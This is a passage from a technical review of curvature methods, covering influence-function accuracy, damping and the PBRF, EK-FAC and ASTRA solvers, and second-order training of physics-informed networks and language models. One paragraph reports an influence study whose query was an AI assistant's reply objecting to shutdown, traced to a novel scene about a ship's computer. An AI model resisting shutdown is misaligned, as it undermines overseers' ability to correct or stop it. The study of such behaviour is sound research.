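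As with the Newton step, exact null directions do little harm if one uses the pseudoinverse of G. Tiny and negative eigenvalues are worse. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports that when conjugate gradient was applied to the undamped Hessian of a vision-language model, it repeatedly encountered negative curvature and stopped early, and the influence estimates were unstable.

### Why an optimiser can tolerate a worse inverse

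Suppose damping halves the Newton step along some eigenvector. An optimiser computes a new gradient after every step, so on a quadratic loss less than 1 per cent of the initial distance to the minimum along that eigenvector remains after seven steps. An influence estimate applies the inverse only once, so that eigenvector's contribution stays at half its true value.

The error can change the conclusion. In terms of eigenvectors, the score (the formula without the factor 1/N) is

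Σᵢ (vᵢᵀ∇ℓ(q)) (vᵢᵀ∇ℓ(z)) / λᵢ.

If the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and 0.001, and the gradients for z and q in its eigenbasis are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the influence score is 1 − 10 = −9, so z hurts the model on q. Damping that adds 0.01 to each eigenvalue changes the score to 0.99 − 0.91 = 0.08, which makes z appear slightly helpful.

The best argument for heavy damping in training was that gradient noise swamps the flat directions. That argument is weaker for influence functions, because both gradients come from single known examples and contain no sampling noise. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that an optimiser can use extra computation either to improve the inverse or to take more steps, and that more steps are often the better choice when gradients are noisy. Attribution does not have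 the option of taking more steps.

### Do the estimates match retraining?

Basu and colleagues began with networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on the Iris dataset of 150 flowers. They trained each network for 60,000 iterations, then removed one example at a time and continued training from the final parameters for 7,500 steps. They used Spearman correlation to compare the true and estimated changes in loss on the worst-predicted test flower. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

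With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the correlation was 0.97. Without it, H was singular, and the correlation fell to 0.51 even with damping of 0.001. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Replacing the exact inverse with a stochastic approximation made little difference, so error in computing the inverse was not the main cause of the low correlations.

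For larger networks, Basu and colleagues tested the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
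| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Larger networks generally did worse, and weight decay did not always help. With 40 images per entry, chance alone can move a correlation by 0.15 or so. On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining there was unreliable. Two more epochs on the complete dataset changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

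Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth. The largest eigenvalue of H did grow with the network, as Basu and colleagues had seen, but the estimates got no worse. That counts against their suggestion that high curvature was to blame. (It was always an odd suspect, since the inverse depends mostly on the smallest eigenvalues.)

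In their repetition, however, Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for its weights. With the other layers fixed, cross-entropy is convex in those weights, which removes much of the trouble that depth and width could cause. If Basu and colleagues used all the layers, as their formulas suggest, the two experiments differ and both results could be right.

The two groups agree that the estimates match retraining poorly for large networks on larger datasets. Epifano and colleagues attribute this to the retraining test. On MNIST, the loss fluctuated during retraining instead of settling, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. They also show that a good match and a poor one can both have a Spearman correlation of about 0.85. The effect of one of N training examples shrinks as 1/N, from about 0.007 for Iris to 0.00002 for MNIST,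 but the randomness of training does not shrink with it.

### The question that damped estimates answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the estimates are accurate answers to a different question. Let θₛ be the parameters at the end of training, whether or not training has converged. Their proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is the θ that minimises

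average of Dᵢ(θ) − εℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence that measures how far the network's output on example i has moved from its output at θₛ. For squared error, it is the loss with the network's own earlier predictions as the targets. The last term penalises movement of the parameters. Minimising the objective therefore makes the network do worse on z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters nearly the same.

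At ε = 0 the answer is θₛ itself, because Dᵢ and its slope are both zero there. The zero slope also removes the residual term from the second derivative, which leaves G + λI. The minimiser thus starts to move at the rate

(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ(z),

which is the influence formula with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix in place of H. *Steering by Influence* (2026) likewise treats the damped formula as the exact influence for this objective and not as an approximation to the original one.

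Bae and colleagues split the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three come from changing what is estimated: starting at the trained parameters instead of from scratch, adding damping, and stopping before convergence. The other two are errors in estimating this new quantity, from the linear approximation and from the solver. The first three dominated in every neural network they tried, and the two errors were usually at least ten times smaller. The table gives Spearman correlations between influence estimates and three kinds of ground truth on MNIST.

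| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deleted examples per network, correlations between about −0.45 and 0.45 could be chance. The influence estimates still clearly match the PBRF, so they are not meaningless.

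Changing the question only partly solves the problem. Someone who asks what a model would have done without a document wants to know about training, and the table's results on that are not very encouraging. The new question also depends on λ, which the data do not determine. In the example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.001, the score is −8.1 for λ = 0.0001 and 0.08 for λ = 0.01, and each is correct for its own λ. The answer also depends on which parameters the network uses to represent its function. For the product network ab at its minimum, damping multiplies the score by (a² + b²)/(a² + b² + λ). With λ = 1, this factor is 0.67 at a = b = 1 and 0.99 at a = 10, b = 0.1, although both networks compute the same function.

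Bae and colleagues also found that stronger damping reduces the solver and linearisation errors but widens the gap to undamped retraining. An estimate can therefore agree better with the PBRF because the PBRF is further from the retraining result that influence functions were meant to predict. They argue that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not need an exact prediction of retraining. That is reasonable when the results can be checked independently, but the argument does not extend to claims about why a model behaves as it does.

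### Influence functions for language models

By 2023, the obstacle to using influence functions on language models was multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian. The usual method, LiSSA, approximates this product with a Neumann series computed on mini-batches, and often needs thousands of matrix-vector products per query. Grosse, Bae and colleagues replaced LiSSA with EK-FAC, an eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, and applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

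EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the average squared gradient along each of them, instead of multiplying the eigenvalues of the two small matrices. This gives the correct curvature of 1 in the earlier example, where K-FAC estimated about 2,500. Damping adds λ to each measured value, which avoids the unwanted terms of K-FAC's factored damping. All queries share one decomposition per model. In tests on smaller networks, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and the solve was orders of magnitude faster.

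One query was a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the query and little else. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages shared the query's theme, and the top one was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer does not want its crew to leave. Influence fell almost to zero when key phrases appeared in the reverse order.

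These findings hold for the PBRF, and Grosse and colleagues say that they did not examine how well it describes training. They also left out the attention layers and searched only part of the training text.

### Does a more accurate inverse give better attribution?

Later work uses a test that is less sensitive to noise, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, typically half of it each time, and average the results over several random seeds. For each subset, they add up the influence scores of its examples. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the retrained models' actual results on the query. Removing half the data has a much larger effect than removing one example, and averaging reduces the noise that made the earlier comparisons unreliable.

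In *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues applied this test to small tanh networks trained on 1,617 images of digits, with about 5,000 retrainings per setting. They compared the full Hessian with four successively cruder substitutes: G, G without the curvature between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. More accurate matrices consistently gave higher scores. The table shows how much of the fall in LDS from H to K-FAC came from each simplification in a network of depth 8.

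| Simplification | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H to G | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Dropping curvature between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Using K-FAC's eigenvectors (EK-FAC) | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Using K-FAC's eigenvalues | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The first row shows that early in training, replacing H with G caused only 3.5 per cent of the numerical error but most of the loss in LDS. This matters for the argument of Bae and colleagues because it means the residual term that the PBRF leaves out by design can carry information about retraining. After 1,000 epochs the term hardly mattered, and the gaps between all the methods had narrowed. Hong and colleagues used no damping and discarded eigenvalues smaller than 10⁻⁴ in magnitude. They did not vary this cut-off, which could affect the ranking of the methods.

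Wang and colleagues improve the solve for larger networks. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and refines it by repeating

x ← x − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G + λI)x − ∇ℓ(q)],

where P is the EK-FAC matrix and each iteration estimates the product with G on a mini-batch. This gives an influence estimate the repeated correction that an optimiser gets anyway. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations.

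It raised the LDS in almost every setting, including image classifiers and a fine-tuned GPT-2. Single-model scores were around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several trained models often raised them to 0.6. For the convolutional network, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the averaged score was 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. A correlation of 0.6 is far from perfect, but much better than the single-example comparisons had led people to expect.

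The gain came largely from flat directions. Wang and colleagues show that stopping a Neumann series after J iterations with step size α adds damping of about 1/(αJ). With α = 0.1 and 1,000 iterations, the added damping is about 0.01, a hundred times the 10⁻⁴ they had chosen for this experiment. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, they restricted the solution to eigenvectors with eigenvalues above a threshold, which they lowered from 0.1 to 0.00001 by a factor of ten at a time. The LDS was substantially lower when they left out the small eigenvalues, and it kept rising after the steep directions had converged.

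A stable solve is inadequate if its stability comes from ignoring curvature. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, a damped matrix built from a limited set of gradients was easy to invert, but outside the span of those gradients its inverse is a multiple of the identity. The resulting scores were close to plain gradient similarity, the dot product of the two gradients without the Hessian.

The evidence is thinner for language-model pretraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed all the sentences they could find with a given property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained GPT-2-type models with and without them on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For queries that only the model trained on all the data got right, they checked whether influence scores pointed to the removed sentences. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions. Gradient similarity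 was consistently the weakest method, so some correction for curvature helped.

The results varied widely by property. For the 5.6-billion-token model, up to 86 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the target when it was a phrase like "there are few", but at most 30 per cent did when it was a reflexive such as "himself", which BM25, a standard keyword search, found perfectly. For facts, the figure was at most 35 per cent. Many of the top-ranked sentences without the target were still relevant, for instance because they mentioned one of the two names in a fact.

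Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction, although it had mattered considerably in the small networks of Hong and colleagues. They compressed the gradients and rescaled them all to the same length, and either step could hide the difference. They also measured whether the top-ranked sentences had the right property, not whether the method predicted the result of retraining. The LDS would test that prediction directly, but Wang and colleagues had to fine-tune 1,000 models to compute it for GPT-2, and pretraining that many takes far more compute. Storing or recomputing the gradient of every training example is a separate bottleneck from the solve, according to *LoRIF* (2026).

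## When does correcting for curvature improve training?

Correcting for curvature helps most when the gradient is nearly exact and the task requires a very low loss. Both conditions hold for physics-informed neural networks, which are small networks that solve differential equations. Second-order methods have recently brought the accuracy of some of these networks close to the limits of double-precision arithmetic. In language-model pretraining, gradients are noisy and training stops well short of a minimum. Accurate Gauss-Newton steps can still reduce the number of updates several-fold, but only with enormous batches, and calculating the steps has so far taken more compute than it saves.

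### How differentiation worsens the conditioning

A physics-informed network takes a point in space and time and outputs u, an estimate of a differential equation's solution there. During training, automatic differentiation computes the derivatives of u that appear in the equation at a set of sample points. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two sides of the equation at these points, plus a similar term for the boundary and initial conditions. The method needs no measured data, and if it uses the same points at every step, the training loss has no sampling noise.

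Taking derivatives of a model's output in the loss makes the loss curve much more sharply in some directions than in others. Suppose the output is a sum of ten waves, u(x) = c₁ sin x + c₂ sin 2x + … + c₁₀ sin 10x. If the model is trained to match a known function, the squared error has the same curvature in every coefficient, so the condition number is 1. If it is trained to satisfy u″ = f instead, differentiating twice multiplies the k-th wave by −k², so the curvature in cₖ is proportional to k⁴. The condition number is then 10,000, and with 100 waves it would be 100 million.

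In a neural network, the differential operator acts together with the tangent kernel. Rathore, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Training PINNs*, prove a result for linear equations. If the j-th eigenvalue of the combination falls at least as fast as j^(−2α), for some α above 1/2, the condition number grows at least in proportion to n^α, where n is the number of sample points. (They divide the largest curvature in a region by the constant μ of the PL* condition, so null directions do not make the ratio infinite.)

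The theorem assumes this decay rather than deriving it from the equation, so the measured spectra are more direct evidence. Rathore and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on three differential equations. After training, the largest Hessian eigenvalues exceeded 10⁴ for the convection equation, 10³ for the reaction equation and 10⁵ for the wave equation, while many others were near zero. The part of the loss that contains the differential equation was worse conditioned than the parts for the boundary and initial conditions.

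A convex loss can also be ill-conditioned. In *Fast, Convex and Conditioned Network for Multi-Fidelity Vectors*, Rout (2025) fixed a network's hidden weights at random values and trained only the last layer, which makes the loss convex. For a one-dimensional advection-diffusion equation, the linear system had 1,002 rows, a rank of 14 and a condition number of about 10²¹. Double precision cannot resolve a ratio above about 10¹⁶, so this figure shows only that the matrix is numerically singular. The model solved this easy case well with a pseudoinverse, but it failed once the diffusion coefficient fell below about 0.06 and the solution developed a steep edge. Making each hidden unit respond mainly to its own part of the domain raised the rank and extended the solvable range by more than two orders of magnitude.

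### From Adam to Newton's method

L-BFGS is the usual second-order method for physics-informed networks. When the parameters move by s, the gradient changes by about Hs, where H is the Hessian, so every past step provides a sample of the curvature. L-BFGS combines the most recent samples (100 in the experiments of Rathore and colleagues) into an approximate inverse Hessian. A line search then sets the step length.

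With this approximation as a preconditioner, the largest eigenvalue fell by a factor of 1,000 or more on all three equations. Rathore and colleagues report the same improvement for the condition number, but this is less certain because their Lanczos measurement cannot resolve the smallest eigenvalues. Multiplying H by a small constant would also shrink the largest eigenvalue, without changing the condition number. The training results are better evidence, and the table gives the lowest relative error each method reached (the size of the error divided by the size of the true solution).

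| Method | Convection | Reaction | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 6.0% | 2.1% | 34.9% |
| L-BFGS | 0.8% | 3.8% | 33.5% |
| Adam, then L-BFGS | 0.4% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Adam, L-BFGS, then Newton-CG | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

Starting with Adam probably helps because L-BFGS, like Newton's method, is attracted to saddle points. Once Adam has moved past them, L-BFGS can deal with the ill-conditioning. But L-BFGS often stopped too early because its line search could find no acceptable step, even though the gradient norm was still about 0.01 or 0.001.

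The group's own method, NysNewton-CG, continued from there with damped Newton steps, which it computes by conjugate gradient (CG) using a low-rank approximation of H as the preconditioner. It reduced the loss by a further factor of 16 to 18 on each equation, while gradient descent from the same parameters made no progress. This suggests that curvature was impeding training, since a poor local minimum would have stopped both methods.

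A Newton-CG step took 5, 20 and 322 times as long as an L-BFGS step on the three equations, so the group used Newton-CG only at the end. The extra work was worthwhile because the error falls roughly in proportion to the square root of the loss. On the convection equation, the error was about 10 per cent at a loss of 10⁻³ and about 1 per cent at a loss of 10⁻⁵.

### Stopping early because of rounding

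Physics-informed networks are known to reach a loss close to zero while the solution is badly wrong. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, found that single precision was stopping L-BFGS too soon, although many researchers had blamed local minima. PyTorch's L-BFGS stops when the parameters change by less than 10⁻⁷, but neighbouring single-precision numbers just above 1 are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. Useful small steps can therefore round to zero, which triggers the stopping rule before the optimiser has converged.

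In single precision, all 2,000 random initialisations failed on a convection equation. When Xu and colleagues switched a failed network to double precision and continued training, the loss fell only slightly further but the error dropped steeply, so the failed and correct solutions lay in the same valley of the loss. Training entirely in double precision reduced the relative mean absolute error from 69 to 0.6 per cent on this equation and from 97 to 1.6 per cent on the Allen-Cahn equation, a standard test problem with sharp boundaries between regions.

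On a reaction equation, double precision reduced a plain network's error to 2.7 per cent, but Xu and colleagues list four specialised architectures that did better. Double precision also takes more time. *Comparison of neural and spline representations for physics-informed learning* (2026) reports that it reduced the error on a Poisson equation about tenfold but made the computation significantly longer. In *Curvature-aware dynamic precision approach for physics-informed neural networks*, Shao, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2026) used the curvature information in L-BFGS to decide when to switch precision, which reduced the time while keeping the accuracy of double precision.

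### Gauss-Newton steps near machine precision

The Gauss-Newton matrix G suits these problems because the residual term shrinks to zero as the network approaches an exact solution of the equation. The networks are also small enough for direct linear algebra. Webb, Jerad and Cartis (2026), in *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, use networks of about 1,400 to 17,000 parameters and compute each step as follows.

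1. Compress the Jacobian J to a small square matrix by taking random combinations of its rows and columns. The recommended width is between a third and a half of the number of parameters.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of this matrix, which gives the damped step for any amount of damping at little extra cost.
3. Choose the damping so that ρ, the actual fall in the loss divided by the predicted fall, matches a target.
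4. Convert the step back to the full parameter space and accept it only if the loss falls.

Webb and colleagues aim for a ρ of at most 0.2 early in training and at least 0.5 later. The early target is unusual, because Martens's rule would increase the damping whenever ρ fell below 0.25. They argue that a large early reduction in the loss can lead to a poor solution, so they first take long steps in search of a region that needs little damping, and only then concentrate on reducing the loss. Working with J instead of JᵀJ also avoids squaring the condition number.

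| Equation | Relative error in other recent work | Webb and colleagues, single precision | Webb and colleagues, double precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Wave | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Poisson, 5 dimensions | about 10⁻⁷ | – | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Poisson, 10 dimensions | about 10⁻⁵ | – | 6.0 × 10⁻¹² |
| Navier-Stokes | 0.014 | – | 0.00011 |

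The double-precision run on the Burgers equation took 331 steps and under six minutes on one GPU, and the single-precision run took under ten seconds. The comparison figures come from other groups' papers, so the errors are easier to compare than the run times. Physics-informed networks can evidently succeed in single precision, at least when the solver uses it carefully. Some obstacles remain with this method, since the Navier-Stokes result is far from the limit of double precision.

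The 1993 warning by Saarinen and colleagues about higher-order methods has proved too pessimistic for small problems without noise. *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) analyses the convergence of damped Newton and Gauss-Newton training for overparameterised networks. Scaling up may be harder, as *IGA-ODIL* (2026) notes that the Gauss-Newton systems for these networks are often singular or numerically unstable, which limits second-order methods on large problems.

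### Do a few directions suffice?

If most of the useful progress lay in a few directions, an optimiser could ignore the rest of the Hessian. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* tests this by restricting each step to a small set of Hessian eigenvectors. It picks those with the largest gradient components, using just enough to account for a fixed share of the gradient's squared length, such as 99.9 per cent. The set can change at every step.

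On a two-dimensional Poisson equation, with a network of 1,981 parameters, the restricted runs used a median of only 10 to 16 directions per Gauss-Newton step. With a line search, they reached relative errors between 0.8 and 2.3 millionths, compared with 0.4 and 1.8 millionths for the two unrestricted runs. But they needed 1,300 to 2,580 steps to bring the loss below 10⁻⁹, while the unrestricted runs needed 50 and 70. With adaptive Levenberg-Marquardt damping instead of a line search, the unrestricted method was also 24 to 33 times more accurate than the restricted one.

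The selection rule probably explains much of the slowdown. If two directions have the same removable loss but eigenvalues of 1 and 10⁻⁶, the flat direction accounts for only about a millionth of the gradient's squared length, so the rule leaves it out until the steep direction has converged. Training needs many different directions over time, even though a few are enough for any one step.

Mini-batch noise weakens the method further. On a Burgers equation, with half of the sample points in each batch, the training loss levelled off between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 6 × 10⁻⁴ when the method used the batch gradient to choose directions, while the unrestricted runs got below 5 × 10⁻⁷. Using the full gradient to choose directions gave much better results, but the best of these runs used every numerically reliable direction in a third to a half of their steps. Each result comes from a single random seed, and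 the method saves no time because it decomposes the curvature matrix at every step.

### Full Gauss-Newton steps for language models

The usual optimisers for language models approximate curvature crudely or not at all, so their results do not show what an accurate correction could achieve. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* estimates this by training transformers of 45 million and 150 million parameters on web text with Gauss-Newton steps. It compares these steps with AdamW (Adam with weight decay), Muon and SOAP, after tuning each method's settings, though less thoroughly for the larger model.

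Each Gauss-Newton update replaces the network with its linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one, then minimises the result. The experiments used Muon for this minimisation instead of the traditional solver, conjugate gradient, and ran it on a sequence of small batches that together made up one large batch. A line search on the true loss then set the step length. All runs started from a model that AdamW had trained for 5 per cent of the usual number of tokens.

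The group gave each optimiser a batch so large that a larger one would hardly help, to find the fewest updates possible. The table shows how many updates the 150-million-parameter model needed to reach a loss of 3.25. The token counts are the number of updates multiplied by the batch size.

| Method | Batch size (tokens) | Updates | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
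| Gauss-Newton, one layer at a time | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
| Muon | 40 million | about 860 | 35 billion |

SOAP needed 5.4 times as many updates as full Gauss-Newton. Muon needed 16 times as many updates, but less than three times as many tokens. A layer-by-layer version of Gauss-Newton, which ignores all curvature between layers, needed only 1.4 times as many updates as the full method. K-FAC, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon also ignore this curvature, but the layer-by-layer result suggests that this cannot account for most of the gap between SOAP and full Gauss-Newton. Another variant used the exact cross-entropy loss on the linearised network instead of a quadratic approximation, and performed about as well as full Gauss-Newton.

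### The advantage depends on the batch size

Most of this advantage disappears at more ordinary batch sizes. When the group trained the 150-million-parameter model on a fixed 3 billion tokens, SOAP and Gauss-Newton performed similarly with batches of up to 4 million tokens, and Gauss-Newton was clearly better with larger ones. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 updates, while AdamW ended above 4.4. But AdamW reached 3.4 on the same amount of data with batches of 1.2 million tokens.

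Among the existing optimisers, SOAP did best in this comparison, followed by Muon and then AdamW. Larger batches reduced the number of updates needed to reach a loss of 3.4, but AdamW gained little beyond about 4 million tokens per batch, and SOAP and Muon gained little beyond about 12 million. Gauss-Newton was still improving at 40 million.

Other comparisons also favour the matrix-based methods. The group cites the AlgoPerf benchmark competition, in which Shampoo beat Adam by 28 per cent, and a 2025 project that scaled Muon to a 16-billion-parameter language model and found a 50 per cent improvement over AdamW. But Sophia, which estimates only the diagonal of the Hessian, performed about as well as AdamW in another 2025 study. These results come from different tasks and baselines, so they do not show how the advantage changes with model size.

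### What 54 updates cost

The Gauss-Newton updates are few, but each requires many sequential steps. Muon solved each Gauss-Newton problem in batches of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens. A batch of 240 million tokens therefore takes about 1,800 Muon steps, and 54 updates take about 99,000. These steps have to run one after another, so this version of the method does not shorten training. The group treats ordinary Muon training with the same small batches as the upper limit on its method's performance.

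The group reports a slowdown of about 1.5 times, but its run times imply a much larger one. In the batch-size experiments on the 150-million-parameter model, AdamW, Muon and SOAP took 6 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU. The Gauss-Newton runs took one to three days on four GPUs, or 96 to 288 GPU-hours. The 1.5-times figure may refer to the group's more efficient implementation of the inner steps, which adds only one forward pass to each. The layer-by-layer version took three to seven days on four GPUs.

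The updates were probably not exact Gauss-Newton steps either. Results depended on the inner optimiser and improved when each solve started from the previous solution, as Martens had found with CG. The group takes this as a sign that the inner solves had not converged, and suggests that with better solves, training might need even fewer updates.

### How long a quadratic model stays accurate

An exact Newton step minimises a quadratic model of the loss, so its quality depends on how accurate that model is. Meterez and colleagues tested their quadratic model by training on it in place of the true loss, and did the same with a linearised network that keeps the cross-entropy loss. The table shows the percentage of the training run over which each approximation predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10 per cent. The test stopped at 10 per cent of the run.

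| Batch size (sequences) | Approximation | From 10% of training | From 50% | From 70% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | linearised network | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 | quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 64 | linearised network | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| 64 | quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | linearised network | 0.3 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | quadratic | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 10.0 |

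At batch size 1,024, the run has about 2,900 steps. The quadratic model therefore lasted about 9 steps near the start, 54 from the halfway point, and at least 290 near the end. It lasted longer later in training partly because the learning rate declines, so the parameters move less in each step.

These figures describe the quadratic model's accuracy along the path that Adam takes, and Adam moves only a short way along the flattest directions. An exact Newton step would go all the way to the model's minimum. If an optimiser removes 0.01 per cent of the remaining distance along some direction at every step, it covers about 3 per cent of the distance in 290 steps, while a Newton step would go about 35 times as far. The experiment did not test the model at that distance. An exact step late in training could be very valuable if the model still held there, but the optimiser would need damping or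 a line search in case it did not.

### Why the gains are modest in language models

Gradient noise is probably the main reason that correcting for curvature helps little at ordinary batch sizes, which would explain why accurate Gauss-Newton steps help only once batches are very large. Meterez and colleagues found further evidence when they tested stability by restarting their quadratic model from saved checkpoints, with learning rates and batch sizes between a quarter and four times the original values. At batch sizes 1 and 64, the randomness of the batches determined when training became unstable, while at 1,024 the average curvature did. They froze Adam's preconditioner for this test, which let a few extreme sequences make training diverge in nearly every setting, so they excluded the most extreme 1 per cent of sequences.

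The shape of the loss curve also suggests that noise, rather than slow progress in flat directions, determines the remaining loss. In nearly all the well-tuned runs, the gap between the loss and a fitted limit of 2.502 shrank roughly in inverse proportion to training time, as theory predicts in that case.

Poor curvature estimates matter more once large batches have reduced the gradient noise. SOAP needed 238 more updates than full Gauss-Newton, and using exact curvature within each layer eliminated 214 of them. However, the Gauss-Newton methods also took hundreds of inner steps per update, each on fresh data, so better curvature may not explain the whole improvement.

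The changing Hessian seems to be less of an obstacle than one would expect from how quickly the quadratic model becomes inaccurate. Gauss-Newton made its fastest progress at the start, reaching a loss below 3.75 after ten updates, even though quadratic models are least accurate early in training. A quadratic model can evidently give a useful update direction even if it predicts the loss badly. However, the line search was essential, and an optimiser that reuses old curvature estimates would have to refresh them often early in training.

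The time each step takes matters more for language models than for physics-informed networks. On the wave equation, a Newton-CG step that took 322 times as long was worthwhile because the methods with faster steps had stopped making progress. AdamW is still improving a language model when pretraining ends, so a slower step has to improve the model more than all the AdamW steps that could have run in the same time.

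The measurements by Meterez and colleagues suggest that the flat directions matter to a language model's loss, since most of the removable loss lay in the tail of G. With H in place of G, the removable loss per direction falls faster, as i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.6). The 100,000 steepest of the first 10 million directions would then hold about 4 to 16 per cent of the removable loss in those 10 million, and the flatter directions would hold the rest.

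But noise in the measured gradient could produce a similar pattern. For cross-entropy, the variance of the noise along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is roughly λ/N for a sample of N tokens, so noise adds about 1/(2N) to the apparent removable loss in every direction, however flat. The group computed its curvature products on 10 million tokens. If it also measured the gradient on 10 million tokens, noise would add about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per direction, or 0.5 over 10 million directions. That is large for a model whose loss is around 3, so some of the apparent removable loss in the tail may come from noise.
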